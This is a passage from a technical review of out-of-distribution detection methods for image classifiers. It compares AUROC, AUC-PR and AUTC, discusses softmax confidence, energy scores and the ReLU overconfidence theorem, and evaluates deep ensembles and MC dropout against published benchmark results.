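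*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) still uses these pairings, testing new methods on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and on MNIST against KMNIST. It builds on the method of Charpentier and colleagues. To compare AUC-PR between such papers, readers need to know the size of both groups and which one was treated as the positive class.

### Which metric to prefer

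People still use AUC-PR, usually because AUROC can look too good when positives are rare. If a test has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, a threshold that wrongly accepts 1% of the negatives looks excellent on the ROC curve, but it lets in 20 false positives, as many as there are real positives. Davis and Goadrich argued that precision-recall curves are more informative in such cases, and gave an example from cancer detection in which two algorithms looked similar on the ROC plot but clearly different on the precision-recall plot.

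They also proved that, on a fixed test set, one method's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve is too. AUROC and AUC-PR can therefore rank two methods in opposite orders only if the curves cross, but the disagreement can then be large. In an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one ranking had a lower AUROC than the other (0.813 against 0.875) but a higher AUC-PR (0.514 against 0.038), because it placed more than half of the positives near the top.

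McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, rejected the common rule that AUC-PR is the better metric for unequal groups. They derived formulas that show where the metrics differ. Let F be the share of OOD inputs accepted at some threshold, and A the share of all inputs accepted there. With ID as positive, set the threshold at each ID input's score in turn, and average over the ID inputs:

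AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUC-PR = 1 − (1 − p) · average of (F / A)

In the example of eight inputs, F is zero for the first three ID inputs and 0.5 for the last, where A is 6/8. The formulas again give 0.875 and 0.917. Dividing by A gives extra weight to mistakes near the top of the list, where the threshold has accepted few inputs.

For example, the ranking OOD, ID, ID, ID, OOD, OOD, ID, OOD has an AUROC of 0.625 and an average precision of 0.622. Swapping either the first two inputs or the sixth and seventh corrects one mistake and raises AUROC to 0.688. Average precision rises to 0.747 with the first swap but only to 0.646 with the second.

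McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUROC and AUC-PR should depend on which mistakes matter, not on group sizes. They recommend AUROC for general comparisons, where nobody knows how much each kind of error matters, and for applications such as cancer screening, where missing a positive is the more serious error. They recommend AUC-PR when false positives are expensive, as in choosing a few molecules for costly drug trials. They also warn that AUC-PR can favour improvements in subgroups with more positives. This effect was clear in their simulations but mild and mixed on real data, and the theorem behind it assumes perfectly calibrated scores for one subgroup.

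Their literature search found 424 papers that repeated the rule about unequal groups. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and 135 of the other 257 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The rule was evidently misattributed most often to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at precision-recall curves but did not say that the area under them should replace AUROC. The two positions are therefore closer than the dispute suggests. A precision-recall curve shows what precision to expect in a particular application, while a single area is mostly used to rank methods. For ranking, it matters little whether AUROC is "too high" in absolute terms, as long as better methods get higher values.

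In OOD detection, McDermott and colleagues' advice depends on which group is treated as positive. Suppose the groups are equal in size and two detectors each make one kind of error. The first ranks 10% of the OOD inputs above every ID input, and the second ranks 10% of the ID inputs below every OOD input. Both have an AUROC of 90%. With ID as positive, AUC-PR is 76.0% for the first detector, which confidently accepts some OOD inputs, and 94.9% for the second, which raises false alarms. With OOD as positive, the values swap. If accepting an unfamiliar input is the dangerous error, there is a decent argument for using AUC-PR with ID as positive.

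That argument works for comparing scores on one test set, but not well across several, because the share of OOD inputs in a benchmark usually reflects the size of a dataset rather than how often unfamiliar inputs occur in use. AUROC is the safer default for comparisons across test sets. AUC-PR is a useful addition if the paper states the positive class and the group sizes, and McDermott and colleagues don't object to reporting both.

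### Separation and the AUTC proposal

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to both metrics. If every ID input scores 0.51 and every OOD input 0.49, AUROC and AUC-PR are perfect, but only a threshold in that narrow gap separates them. They prefer a detector with a wide gap, because a slightly wrong threshold then causes fewer errors.

Their alternative is the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC. It requires scores between 0 and 1. For every threshold in that range, compute the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged and the share of OOD inputs missed. AUTC is the average of the areas under these two curves, and lower is better. The definition reduces to something very simple:

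AUTC = (1 − difference between the two groups' mean scores) / 2

In the original example, the mean scores are 0.7 for ID and 0.4 for OOD, so AUTC is 0.35. Group sizes and the choice of positive class do not affect it. But halving every score raises AUTC to 0.425, although the ranking is the same and half the old threshold works equally well. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list this sensitivity to rescaling as a limitation. It is serious for energy and density scores, which have no natural range from 0 to 1, because the result depends on how the researcher rescales them to that range.

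The choice of metric can reverse a comparison. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, which adjusts softmax confidence, and SNGP, which adds an approximate Gaussian process to a network, on CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet. ODIN had the better AUROC (99.11% against 97.38%), but SNGP had the better AUTC (26.42% against 33.57%, where lower is better).

### What these numbers leave out

A deployed detector needs one threshold for all inputs, while a benchmark evaluates each OOD set separately. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set ODIN's threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. With that threshold fixed, the detector missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet, 11.4% of the LSUN scenes and 50.9% of the SVHN house numbers. Its AUROC on SVHN was 89.90%, and a reader would be unlikely to guess from that figure that it missed half the images. Using CIFAR-100 to choose a stricter threshold reduced the SVHN misses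 to 17.0%, but the detector then rejected 19.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

When ID is the positive class, the FPR95 threshold depends only on ID data, so someone could set it in advance. If OOD is the positive class instead, the threshold changes with each OOD set. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding, points out that FPR95 still relies on one arbitrary threshold. A factory that can inspect only 1% of its good welds by hand would need the false positive rate at a 99% true positive rate instead.

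A classifier is calibrated if about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. Elflein measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A prior network on Fashion-MNIST had an AUC-PR above 93% on every OOD set except the out-of-range one, and it classified 93.9% of the clothing correctly, but its average calibration gap was 72 percentage points. With accuracy that high, the gap must come mostly from confidence that is far too low. The network's uncertainty score ranked inputs usefully, but its stated probabilities were badly misleading if taken literally.

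When AUROC is used to measure outlier detection, it doesn't account for whether the classifier gets the ID inputs right. In the worked example, the ID input with a score of 0.4 lowers AUROC, but a low score is what a user would want if the classifier has put that input in the wrong class. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) shows that the same AUROC formula can measure the detection of either outliers or misclassified inputs, depending on which of them the label marks. A high value on one task doesn't imply a high value on the other. AUTC has the same gap.

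**Failures inside an average.** Elflein's energy score on Fashion-MNIST averages 82.7% AUC-PR over the six OOD sets, which sounds fairly good even though the score fails completely on one of them. Averages can also mislead when the sets have different sizes. Boyd and colleagues warn that a task with a large share of positives has a high minimum AUC-PR, so it can contribute more to the mean than harder tasks even if the detector fails on it completely. They recommend averaging normalised AUC-PR values instead.

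## Softmax confidence and energy from a single network

The cheapest uncertainty scores need only one ordinary classifier and one prediction per input. Three of them are simple functions of the logits z₁ to zₖ:

Softmax confidence = 1 / (exp(z₁ − m) + … + exp(zₖ − m)), where m is the highest logit

Entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ), where p₁ to pₖ are the softmax probabilities

Energy = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

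High confidence, low entropy and low energy all count as signs that an input is familiar. The earlier example, with logits 3, 1 and 0, has a confidence of 84%, an entropy of 0.52 (the maximum for three classes is ln 3, or 1.10) and an energy of −3.17. Adding ten to every logit leaves confidence and entropy unchanged but lowers the energy to −13.17, because energy also depends on the overall level of the logits.

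With two classes, confidence and entropy always rank inputs in the same order. With more classes, the rankings can differ a little. For example, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% give the same confidence as 50%, 25% and 25%, but the entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. Energy is roughly the highest logit with its sign reversed. The two differ by at most ln k for k classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes.

### Why confidence rises far from the data

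*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, become almost certain about nearly any input that is large enough. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof has four steps.

1. Every ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, each logit is just a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. There are finitely many on-off patterns, and they divide the space of all possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions.
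2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α, so that it moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one of them can't come back to it. With only finitely many regions available, the line must at some point enter one and stay there for good.
3. In that last region, logit i equals α·sᵢ + aᵢ. The slope sᵢ depends on the direction of x, and aᵢ is a constant. The class with the largest slope wins, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
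4. Softmax confidence equals 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes). As the leads grow, the sum shrinks to zero, so confidence tends to 1 and entropy to 0.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average and max pooling, and "leaky" ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. It assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network where two classes do. It does not cover directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope, but a randomly chosen direction almost never has such a tie. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit.

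Dividing all the logits by a constant, as ODIN does, only delays the effect. The softmax confidence of each network in an ensemble also approaches 1 in this way, though the networks may predict different classes.

If a two-class network has logits 2t and t at distance t from the origin, its confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

| t | Confidence | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.69 |
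| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | −2.31 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.040 | −10.01 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | −20.00 |

Energy falls without limit, so by all three scores the input looks more familiar the farther away it is.

Energy doesn't have to fall like this, however. If the logits are −t and −2t instead, confidence at t = 5 is still 0.993, but energy is +4.99 and keeps rising. Energy falls when the largest slope is positive and rises when all the slopes are negative, and the theorem allows both. In practice it often falls. Elflein trained an ordinary classifier on three clusters of points in a plane and found that its energy fell with distance from the clusters.

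Hein and colleagues also proved that this failure does not occur in radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from the data, all the bumps shrink towards zero, so the logits become equal and confidence falls to its minimum.

Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for an MNIST classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Pixel values in the out-of-range set are 255 times too large, so we would expect softmax confidence to do badly on it. Elflein's ordinary Fashion-MNIST classifier had an AUC-PR of 33.71% on that set, only three points above the minimum possible score.

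### Constant and noise images in the normal range

Valid images can't be arbitrarily far from the all-zero image. For images of 28 × 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, the distance is at most 28. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images in this range. Only experiments can show how a network responds to them, and the results vary a lot.

Comparable figures for noise come from Hein and colleagues and from *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021). Both groups blurred random images and then rescaled them to the full range of pixel values. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of softmax confidence for ordinary classifiers.

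| Training data | Smoothed noise, Hein and colleagues | Smoothed noise, Meinke and colleagues | Uniform noise, Meinke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8 | – | – |
| SVHN | 94.3 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.7 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 86.6 | 82.7 |
| Nine types of animal from ImageNet | – | 98.9 | 99.3 |

The two groups' results differ by 15 points or more on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues started half of their noise images from training images with shuffled pixels, which keeps the original colours and may make the noise harder to reject. The classifiers' error rates on CIFAR-10 also differed, at about 5% for Meinke and colleagues and about 9% for the older classifier of Hein and colleagues.

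Smoothed noise was harder to detect than any of the four natural sets with the older CIFAR-10 classifier, but easier than the natural sets with the newer one. The older classifier's AUROC on the natural sets was between 85% and 87%. Both groups still found noise harder to detect with CIFAR-100 than with CIFAR-10, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had.

Softmax confidence detected constant images well in Elflein's main experiments. If the tables' columns are in alphabetical order, its AUC-PR was 97.54% on Fashion-MNIST and 98.66% on CIFAR-10, with similar figures for noise. On the two tabular tasks, its AUC-PR was only 34% to 51% for constants and noise, which is no better than guessing if the groups are equal in size.

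A classifier that does well on random images may still do badly on similar ones. Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled-up noise images back into the valid range. With a scaling factor of about 8, this sets roughly seven in eight colour values to the maximum and leaves a pale, speckled image. The CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these clipped images. Its average confidence on real test photographs was 94.9%, so many of the clipped images would be hard to distinguish from real photographs by confidence alone.

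They also searched for bad cases by changing each pixel of a smoothed noise image by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence. The resulting images still looked like noise, but AUROC on CIFAR-10 dropped from 82.7% to 3.5%. Randomly drawn noise is a useful test of typical noise, but good results on it don't guarantee safety.

One remedy is to train the network to give every class equal probability when the input is noise. When Hein and colleagues did this, including the worst cases their search could find, AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose to 100% for smoothed noise, to 99.9% for the deliberately altered noise, and from 85.0% to 98.1% for house numbers. But it stayed at about 85% for CIFAR-100 photographs and fell slightly, from 87.2% to 85.8%, for pictures of classrooms. Training on noise evidently helped only with images that look very different from the training photographs.

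The theorem applies to these networks too, because only the weights have changed. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, which is better but still much less than 255.

### Energy as a replacement for softmax confidence

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed energy as a score for any classifier that someone has already trained. It needs no retraining and has no settings to choose. They start from this identity:

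ln(softmax confidence) = energy + highest logit

For a familiar input, the highest logit tends to be high and the energy low. These partly cancel in the softmax confidence, so confidence loses information that energy keeps. In one published example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had nearly the same confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" compares the two scores on six natural OOD sets. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, using energy instead of softmax confidence reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. With CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6% and AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%.

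On two of the six sets, which score is better depends on the metric. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and Textures as OOD data, energy had a better FPR95 than softmax confidence (52.8% against 59.3%) but a worse AUROC (85.2% against 88.5%). SVHN shows the same pattern. The ROC curves must therefore cross. At a loose threshold, energy lets in fewer textures, but it also ranks more of them above most of the CIFAR-10 images. Softmax confidence might be better on these sets when a strict threshold is needed.

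None of the six sets contained constant images or noise, and Elflein's results give some reason to worry about how energy handles such inputs. In a second group of experiments, the energy of ordinary classifiers had an AUC-PR on constant images of 45.26% for CIFAR-10 and 35.50% for Fashion-MNIST, compared with about 98% for softmax confidence in the main experiments. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the networks in the second group were smaller and also did worse on natural images. But it suggests that the overall level of the logits, which energy uses and confidence ignores, can be misleading even at short distances.

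### Does energy measure density?

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for preferring energy. Any energy function can define a probability density over inputs:

p(x) = exp(−energy(x)) / Z

Here Z is the integral of exp(−energy) over all possible inputs, and it makes the total probability equal to one. Nobody can compute Z for a large network, but it is the same for every input. On this view, ranking inputs from lowest to highest energy therefore ranks them from highest to lowest p(x). Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the same justification and drop Z because it is constant.

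The argument has two weak points. The first is that ordinary training does not fit p(x), the density defined by the network, to the data. The usual classification loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding ten to all the logits for one input would leave the loss unchanged but multiply the implied density at that input by about 22,000.

Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that training raises the logit of the correct class and so lowers the energy of the training data. Training probably does have this side effect, which would explain why energy often works, but it doesn't control the energy away from the training data.

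Another weakness is that Z can be infinite. In the two-class example, exp(−energy) equals exp(2t) + exp(t), which grows exponentially with distance. Its integral over all inputs is therefore infinite, so it can't be normalised into a density. Elflein found that the implied density also grew exponentially in a Fashion-MNIST classifier, over the whole range of distances plotted. That classifier had received extra training to give noise a high energy, following the method of Liu and colleagues. If the growth continues beyond that range, as the straight-line behaviour of ReLU networks suggests, the network doesn't define a valid distribution.

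The formula defines a density if it is restricted to valid images, because energy and Z are both finite when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. But that density doesn't cover out-of-range inputs, which energy handles worst, and the training loss still doesn't fit the density to the data. It seems fairer to call energy a useful summary of the logits than an estimate of how probable an input is.

Wu and colleagues try to fix the lack of fit directly by training an existing classifier for ten more rounds. This training raises the energy of transformed copies of the training images, such as rotated or edge-filtered ones, and lowers the energy of the originals. This lets the loss influence the energy just outside the training data without a separate collection of outliers.

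### Forcing the last weights to be negative

Making all the weights in the last layer negative is a small change that can reverse the network's behaviour far from the training data. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which are never negative if that layer ends in ordinary ReLU units. As an input moves outward in a straight line, it eventually enters a final region where these outputs change linearly, so each must either grow or stay constant. If at least one grows, the negative weights make the sum tend to minus infinity.

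To keep the weights negative, Meinke and colleagues write each one as −exp(h) and let training adjust h. They don't apply this to the classifier itself, and the earlier example shows why it would not help there. With logits −t and −2t, both logits fall, but the gap between them still grows and softmax confidence still tends to 1. Instead they train a second, smaller network that estimates the probability q that an input is ID, and combine the two:

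final probability of a class = q × classifier's probability + (1 − q) / k

Far from the data, q tends to 0, so the probability of every class approaches 1/k and the confidence approaches its minimum. The proof requires the growing output mentioned above. Meinke and colleagues searched from 100 random points for directions in which no output grows and found none.

The guarantee concerns inputs infinitely far away, so it may not help on ordinary test sets. The next table shows the AUROC, in percent, for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. "Outlier exposure" means training the classifier to give every class equal probability on each of a large collection of unrelated photographs. The combined model also uses outlier exposure.

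| OOD set | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure only | Combined model | Second network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7 | 77.4 | 76.6 | 56.1 |
| SVHN | 81.9 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 61.0 |
| LSUN classrooms | 76.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 70.4 |
| Smoothed noise | 86.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 29.6 |
| Uniform noise | 82.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 40.9 |

Outlier exposure accounts for practically all of the improvement. The second network, which provides the guarantee, is worse than guessing on both kinds of noise when used alone. Its output can be correct for inputs at infinity but still wrong for noise in the normal pixel range. The combination adds protection against deliberate small changes to OOD images, which was its main purpose, and is almost as accurate as the ordinary classifier (77.2% against 77.4%).

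Energy does not require a second network. Elflein proved that if all the weights in the classifier's last layer are negative, every logit tends to minus infinity and the energy rises without limit, under the same condition that at least one output of the previous layer grows. If this condition holds in every direction, the energy rises at least in proportion to distance, which is fast enough to make Z finite. Making the weights negative therefore also answers the objection that the density may not exist, but it does not fix softmax confidence.

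Elflein tested this on energy models rather than ordinary classifiers. These models learned the class labels and, through sliced score matching, how the density of the data changes from point to point. The figures are AUC-PR in percent. The rows for natural data are averages over five datasets for CIFAR-10 and three for Fashion-MNIST.

| Training data | OOD set | Unrestricted weights | Negative weights |
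|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Natural | 55.7 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 64.2 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 37.8 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Out-of-range | 30.7 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Natural | 92.6 | 91.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 33.7 | 99.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constant | 37.5 | 96.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Out-of-range | 70.0 | 100.0 |

Given the theorem, the perfect results on out-of-range inputs are expected. The theorem doesn't guarantee the large gains on constants and noise, because those inputs lie at only moderate distances. For Fashion-MNIST, the score on handwritten digits fell from 99.2% to 89.1%, a loss that the average over natural data doesn't show. The improvement on natural images for CIFAR-10 surprised Elflein, because distance alone can't explain it. Elflein suggests that the restriction may act as a regulariser, keeping the model from fitting the training data too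 closely, but leaves the question open.

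## Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo (MC) dropout are the two standard ways to get several predictions for the same input. A single network gives one prediction per input, so a score can only measure how that prediction spreads over the classes. With several predictions, a score can also measure whether they agree. Ideally, networks trained on the same data will agree on new inputs of the same kind and disagree on all others.

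### The two procedures

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed deep ensembles as a way to measure uncertainty. They recommend five networks:

1. Give each network its own random starting weights.
2. Train each one separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
3. At test time, run the input through all five networks.
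4. Average the five softmax probabilities for each class. The ensemble predicts the class with the highest average.

Training each network on its own random resample of the training data, as many other ensembles do, made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the random starting weights and data order already made the networks differ enough.

MC dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs only one network:

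1. Train the network with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of its units at every training step.
2. Keep dropout on at test time, when an ordinary classifier would turn it off.
3. Run the same input through the network several times, with a new random choice of units each time.
4. Average the resulting probabilities.

For Monte Carlo dropout, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, ran the network ten times per input and switched off 5% of its units by default.

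| Method | Networks to train | Networks to store | Runs per test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MC dropout with ten runs | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Monte Carlo dropout needs much less computation to train and much less memory to store, but here it takes twice as long as the ensemble at test time if each run takes the same time. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that an ensemble's computation and memory both grow in proportion to the number of networks.

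Each network added to a deep ensemble tends to improve accuracy less than the one before. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so five networks gave almost nine-tenths of the improvement from ten. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tried up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and also found that five gave most of the gain.

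*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) made ensembles smaller by dividing one network into several small independent ones that run in parallel. For CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50, a common network design, a single network had 23.5 million weights, a deep ensemble of four had 94.1 million, and the packed version had 14.6 million. With SVHN house numbers as OOD data, the packed version had an AUROC of 95.2%, compared with 94.7% for the full ensemble.

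### Four scores from several predictions

Let p̄ be the list of class probabilities averaged over the predictions, and let H be the entropy of a list of probabilities. The usual scores for k classes are:

Averaged confidence = the highest probability in p̄

Predictive entropy = H(p̄)

Variance = the average over the k classes of (mean of the squared probabilities − square of the mean probability)

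Mutual information = H(p̄) − the average of H over the individual predictions

Variance and mutual information both measure disagreement. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) interpret mutual information as total uncertainty minus data uncertainty, which leaves uncertainty about the model. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz call mutual information the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the "disagreement" that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define is mutual information multiplied by the number of networks.

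The next table applies all four scores to two networks and two classes.

| Network A | Network B | Averaged confidence | Predictive entropy | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.0225 | 0.063 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

If both networks output (0.5, 0.5), each gives the two classes equal probability. If one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), each gives all the probability to a different class. The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so averaged confidence and predictive entropy are the same, but the variance between the networks and the mutual information are zero in the first case and positive in the second.

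A disagreement score is useful for an ambiguous in-distribution input, such as a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog. Networks that have learned what such images look like should all assign about equal probability to the two classes. Predictive entropy is then high, which wrongly flags the photograph as unfamiliar, but the disagreement score is low because the networks agree.

The same property makes disagreement miss some OOD inputs. Suppose both networks output (0.5, 0.5) for a plain grey square because it has no features of either class. That is the ideal output for a meaningless input, but their disagreement is zero, the same as for a clear photograph that both classify with certainty. The grey square therefore ranks as more familiar than an ordinary photograph for which the networks output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4).

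Training on outliers can make this worse. A network can learn to give every class equal probability on noise, as the previous section described. If every member of an ensemble learns this perfectly, predictive entropy on noise reaches its maximum and disagreement between members falls to zero.

Mutual information also can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of predictions, so its maximum for five networks is 1.61, however many classes there are. Predictive entropy can reach 2.30 with ten classes and 6.91 with a thousand.

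### Early comparisons

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on NotMNIST letters. They compared the distributions of predictive entropy for ensembles and MC dropout, using the same number of predictions for each. Both methods had low entropy on digits. On letters, the ensemble's entropy grew much faster than dropout's as they added predictions, and dropout still gave a cluster of letters an entropy near zero. The ensemble's networks agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1.

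They found the same pattern with networks trained on SVHN house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs. They then pooled the digits and letters and kept only the predictions above a confidence threshold. Every prediction for a letter is wrong, so accuracy falls as more letters pass the threshold. Dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, and the ensembles were much more accurate.

These results favour ensembles, but the paper shows the OOD comparison as histograms, without an AUROC, so it is hard to say how much better the ensembles ranked the inputs.

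Ovadia and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2019, with image, text and advertising data. Their image tests mostly used distorted photographs of familiar objects, with 16 types of distortion at five strengths each. They compared ensembles of ten networks with MC dropout, several other approximate Bayesian methods and temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant chosen on held-out ID data.

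On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the methods were about equally well calibrated under mild distortion, and ensembles were the best calibrated under strong distortion. Ensembles were also the most accurate. To check whether this was only because an ensemble has more weights, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single and dropout networks. The larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong distortion.

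The results on OOD data were less encouraging, as most methods were highly confident about NotMNIST letters after training on digits. For CIFAR-10 networks tested on SVHN, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy, ahead of ensembles and dropout. This doesn't show that it detects OOD data best, because dividing the logits by a constant greater than one also raises the entropy of ID images.

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz built a benchmark called UIMNET in 2021 and reported AUROC. They grouped the thousand ImageNet classes by visual similarity, then took 266 classes from one main branch as ID data and 266 from the other as OOD data. Since all the images came from the same collection, a detector couldn't succeed just by picking up differences between sources. They trained each method sixty times, varying the network size, the settings and the split of the data. The table gives the AUROC, in percent,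 for ResNet-50.

| Method | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 86.9 | – |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 87.4 | 79.2 |
| MC dropout, one network | 85.9 | 52.3 |
| Ensemble of five dropout networks | 87.2 | 79.2 |

Ensembles helped a little when entropy was the score. Two of the benchmark's other methods train an ordinary classifier and attach an extra component that entropy does not use, so their entropy results are in effect repeats of ordinary training and show how much results vary by chance. Single networks in these repeats had AUROCs of 86.0% and 85.9%, while both ensembles had 87.1%. The gain from an ensemble is therefore about one percentage point, and MC dropout was no different from an ordinary network.

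Disagreement, measured by mutual information, was much worse than entropy at detecting OOD images for the same networks. For MC dropout, it was barely better than guessing. At a threshold that accepted about 94% of ID images, the ordinary ensemble flagged 37.5% of OOD images by entropy but only 14.4% by mutual information. A single ordinary network flagged 38.2% by entropy, so the ensemble gave no advantage at this threshold.

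### Disagreement between members that share most of their weights

In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) found an even larger gap on ImageNet. They built five-member ensembles from a large vision transformer. The members shared most of the network, which stayed fixed, and differed only in the last two layers. In their main method, training also encouraged the members to give different answers on difficult training images. The researchers compared several scores for these ensembles and obtained the following AUROC values, in percent.

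| Score | iNaturalist (plants) | OpenImage-O (web photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged confidence | 96.0 | 91.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 96.0 | 91.6 |
| Average of the members' own entropies | 96.0 | 91.6 |
| Average of the members' energies | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Mutual information | 58.6 | 57.6 |
| Predictive diversity score | 97.7 | 94.1 |

Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the members. Each detects iNaturalist images well on its own, but the signal that separates these images from in-distribution images seems to be common to both entropies, so the subtraction removes it.

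Rubinstein and colleagues propose a new measure, the predictive diversity score. It takes the highest probability that any member gives to each class, then adds these up or averages them, which gives the same ranking. The sum is 1 if all the members make the same prediction and 5 if five members are certain of five different classes. This is also a disagreement score, and it would miss the grey square too, since two outputs of (0.5, 0.5) give a sum of 1. Yet it had the best or joint best result on both sets.

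The large gap between these two measures of disagreement is odd, and other figures in the same paper cast doubt on the mutual information result. The ensemble version that worked best on natural OOD sets had an average diversity score of 4.06 on iNaturalist and 1.54 on ImageNet. A score of 4.06 means the members mostly favoured different classes, so mutual information must also be high. The ablation may have combined results from ensembles trained with different settings, so the 58.6% is weak evidence against using mutual information when members are this diverse.

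An ordinary ensemble, trained without encouraging disagreement, had an AUROC of 95.8% on iNaturalist using averaged confidence, the same as a single model. Its diversity score had an AUROC of 59.2%. The members shared a fixed network and differed only in their last two layers, so they had little opportunity to disagree. When Rubinstein and colleagues also varied the training settings between members, the diversity score's AUROC rose to 92.6%. Averaged confidence evidently works even without the differences between members that the diversity score needs.

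Training for disagreement lowered classification accuracy. The version that scored 97.7% on iNaturalist classified 82.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 85.5% for the ordinary ensemble. The version that best detected distorted images classified only 1% correctly, which made it unusable as a classifier.

Other comparisons give mixed results. Laurent and colleagues tested packed ensembles on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as OOD data. With four small networks, AUROC was 83.6% for predictive entropy and 77.1% for mutual information. With sixteen networks of the same width, the values were 86.1% and 85.1%, so the gap shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.0.

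Laurent and colleagues also report that mutual information outperformed the other scores in preliminary tests on ImageNet. But Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the opposite for deep ensembles at ImageNet scale. On some OOD sets, the ensemble's mutual information had an FPR95 30–40% worse than the entropy of a single network. The smaller, separately trained parts of a packed ensemble may disagree in more useful ways, but the conflicting results are a good reason to test mutual information against entropy before choosing it for a new classifier.

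### Why averaging helps if disagreement doesn't

The usual explanation for the success of ensembles is that their members disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis offer another explanation, which treats OOD detection as a two-class classification task (familiar or unfamiliar) and each network in the ensemble as an imperfect detector. Averaging detectors that make different mistakes cancels some of the mistakes, as in any other classification task.

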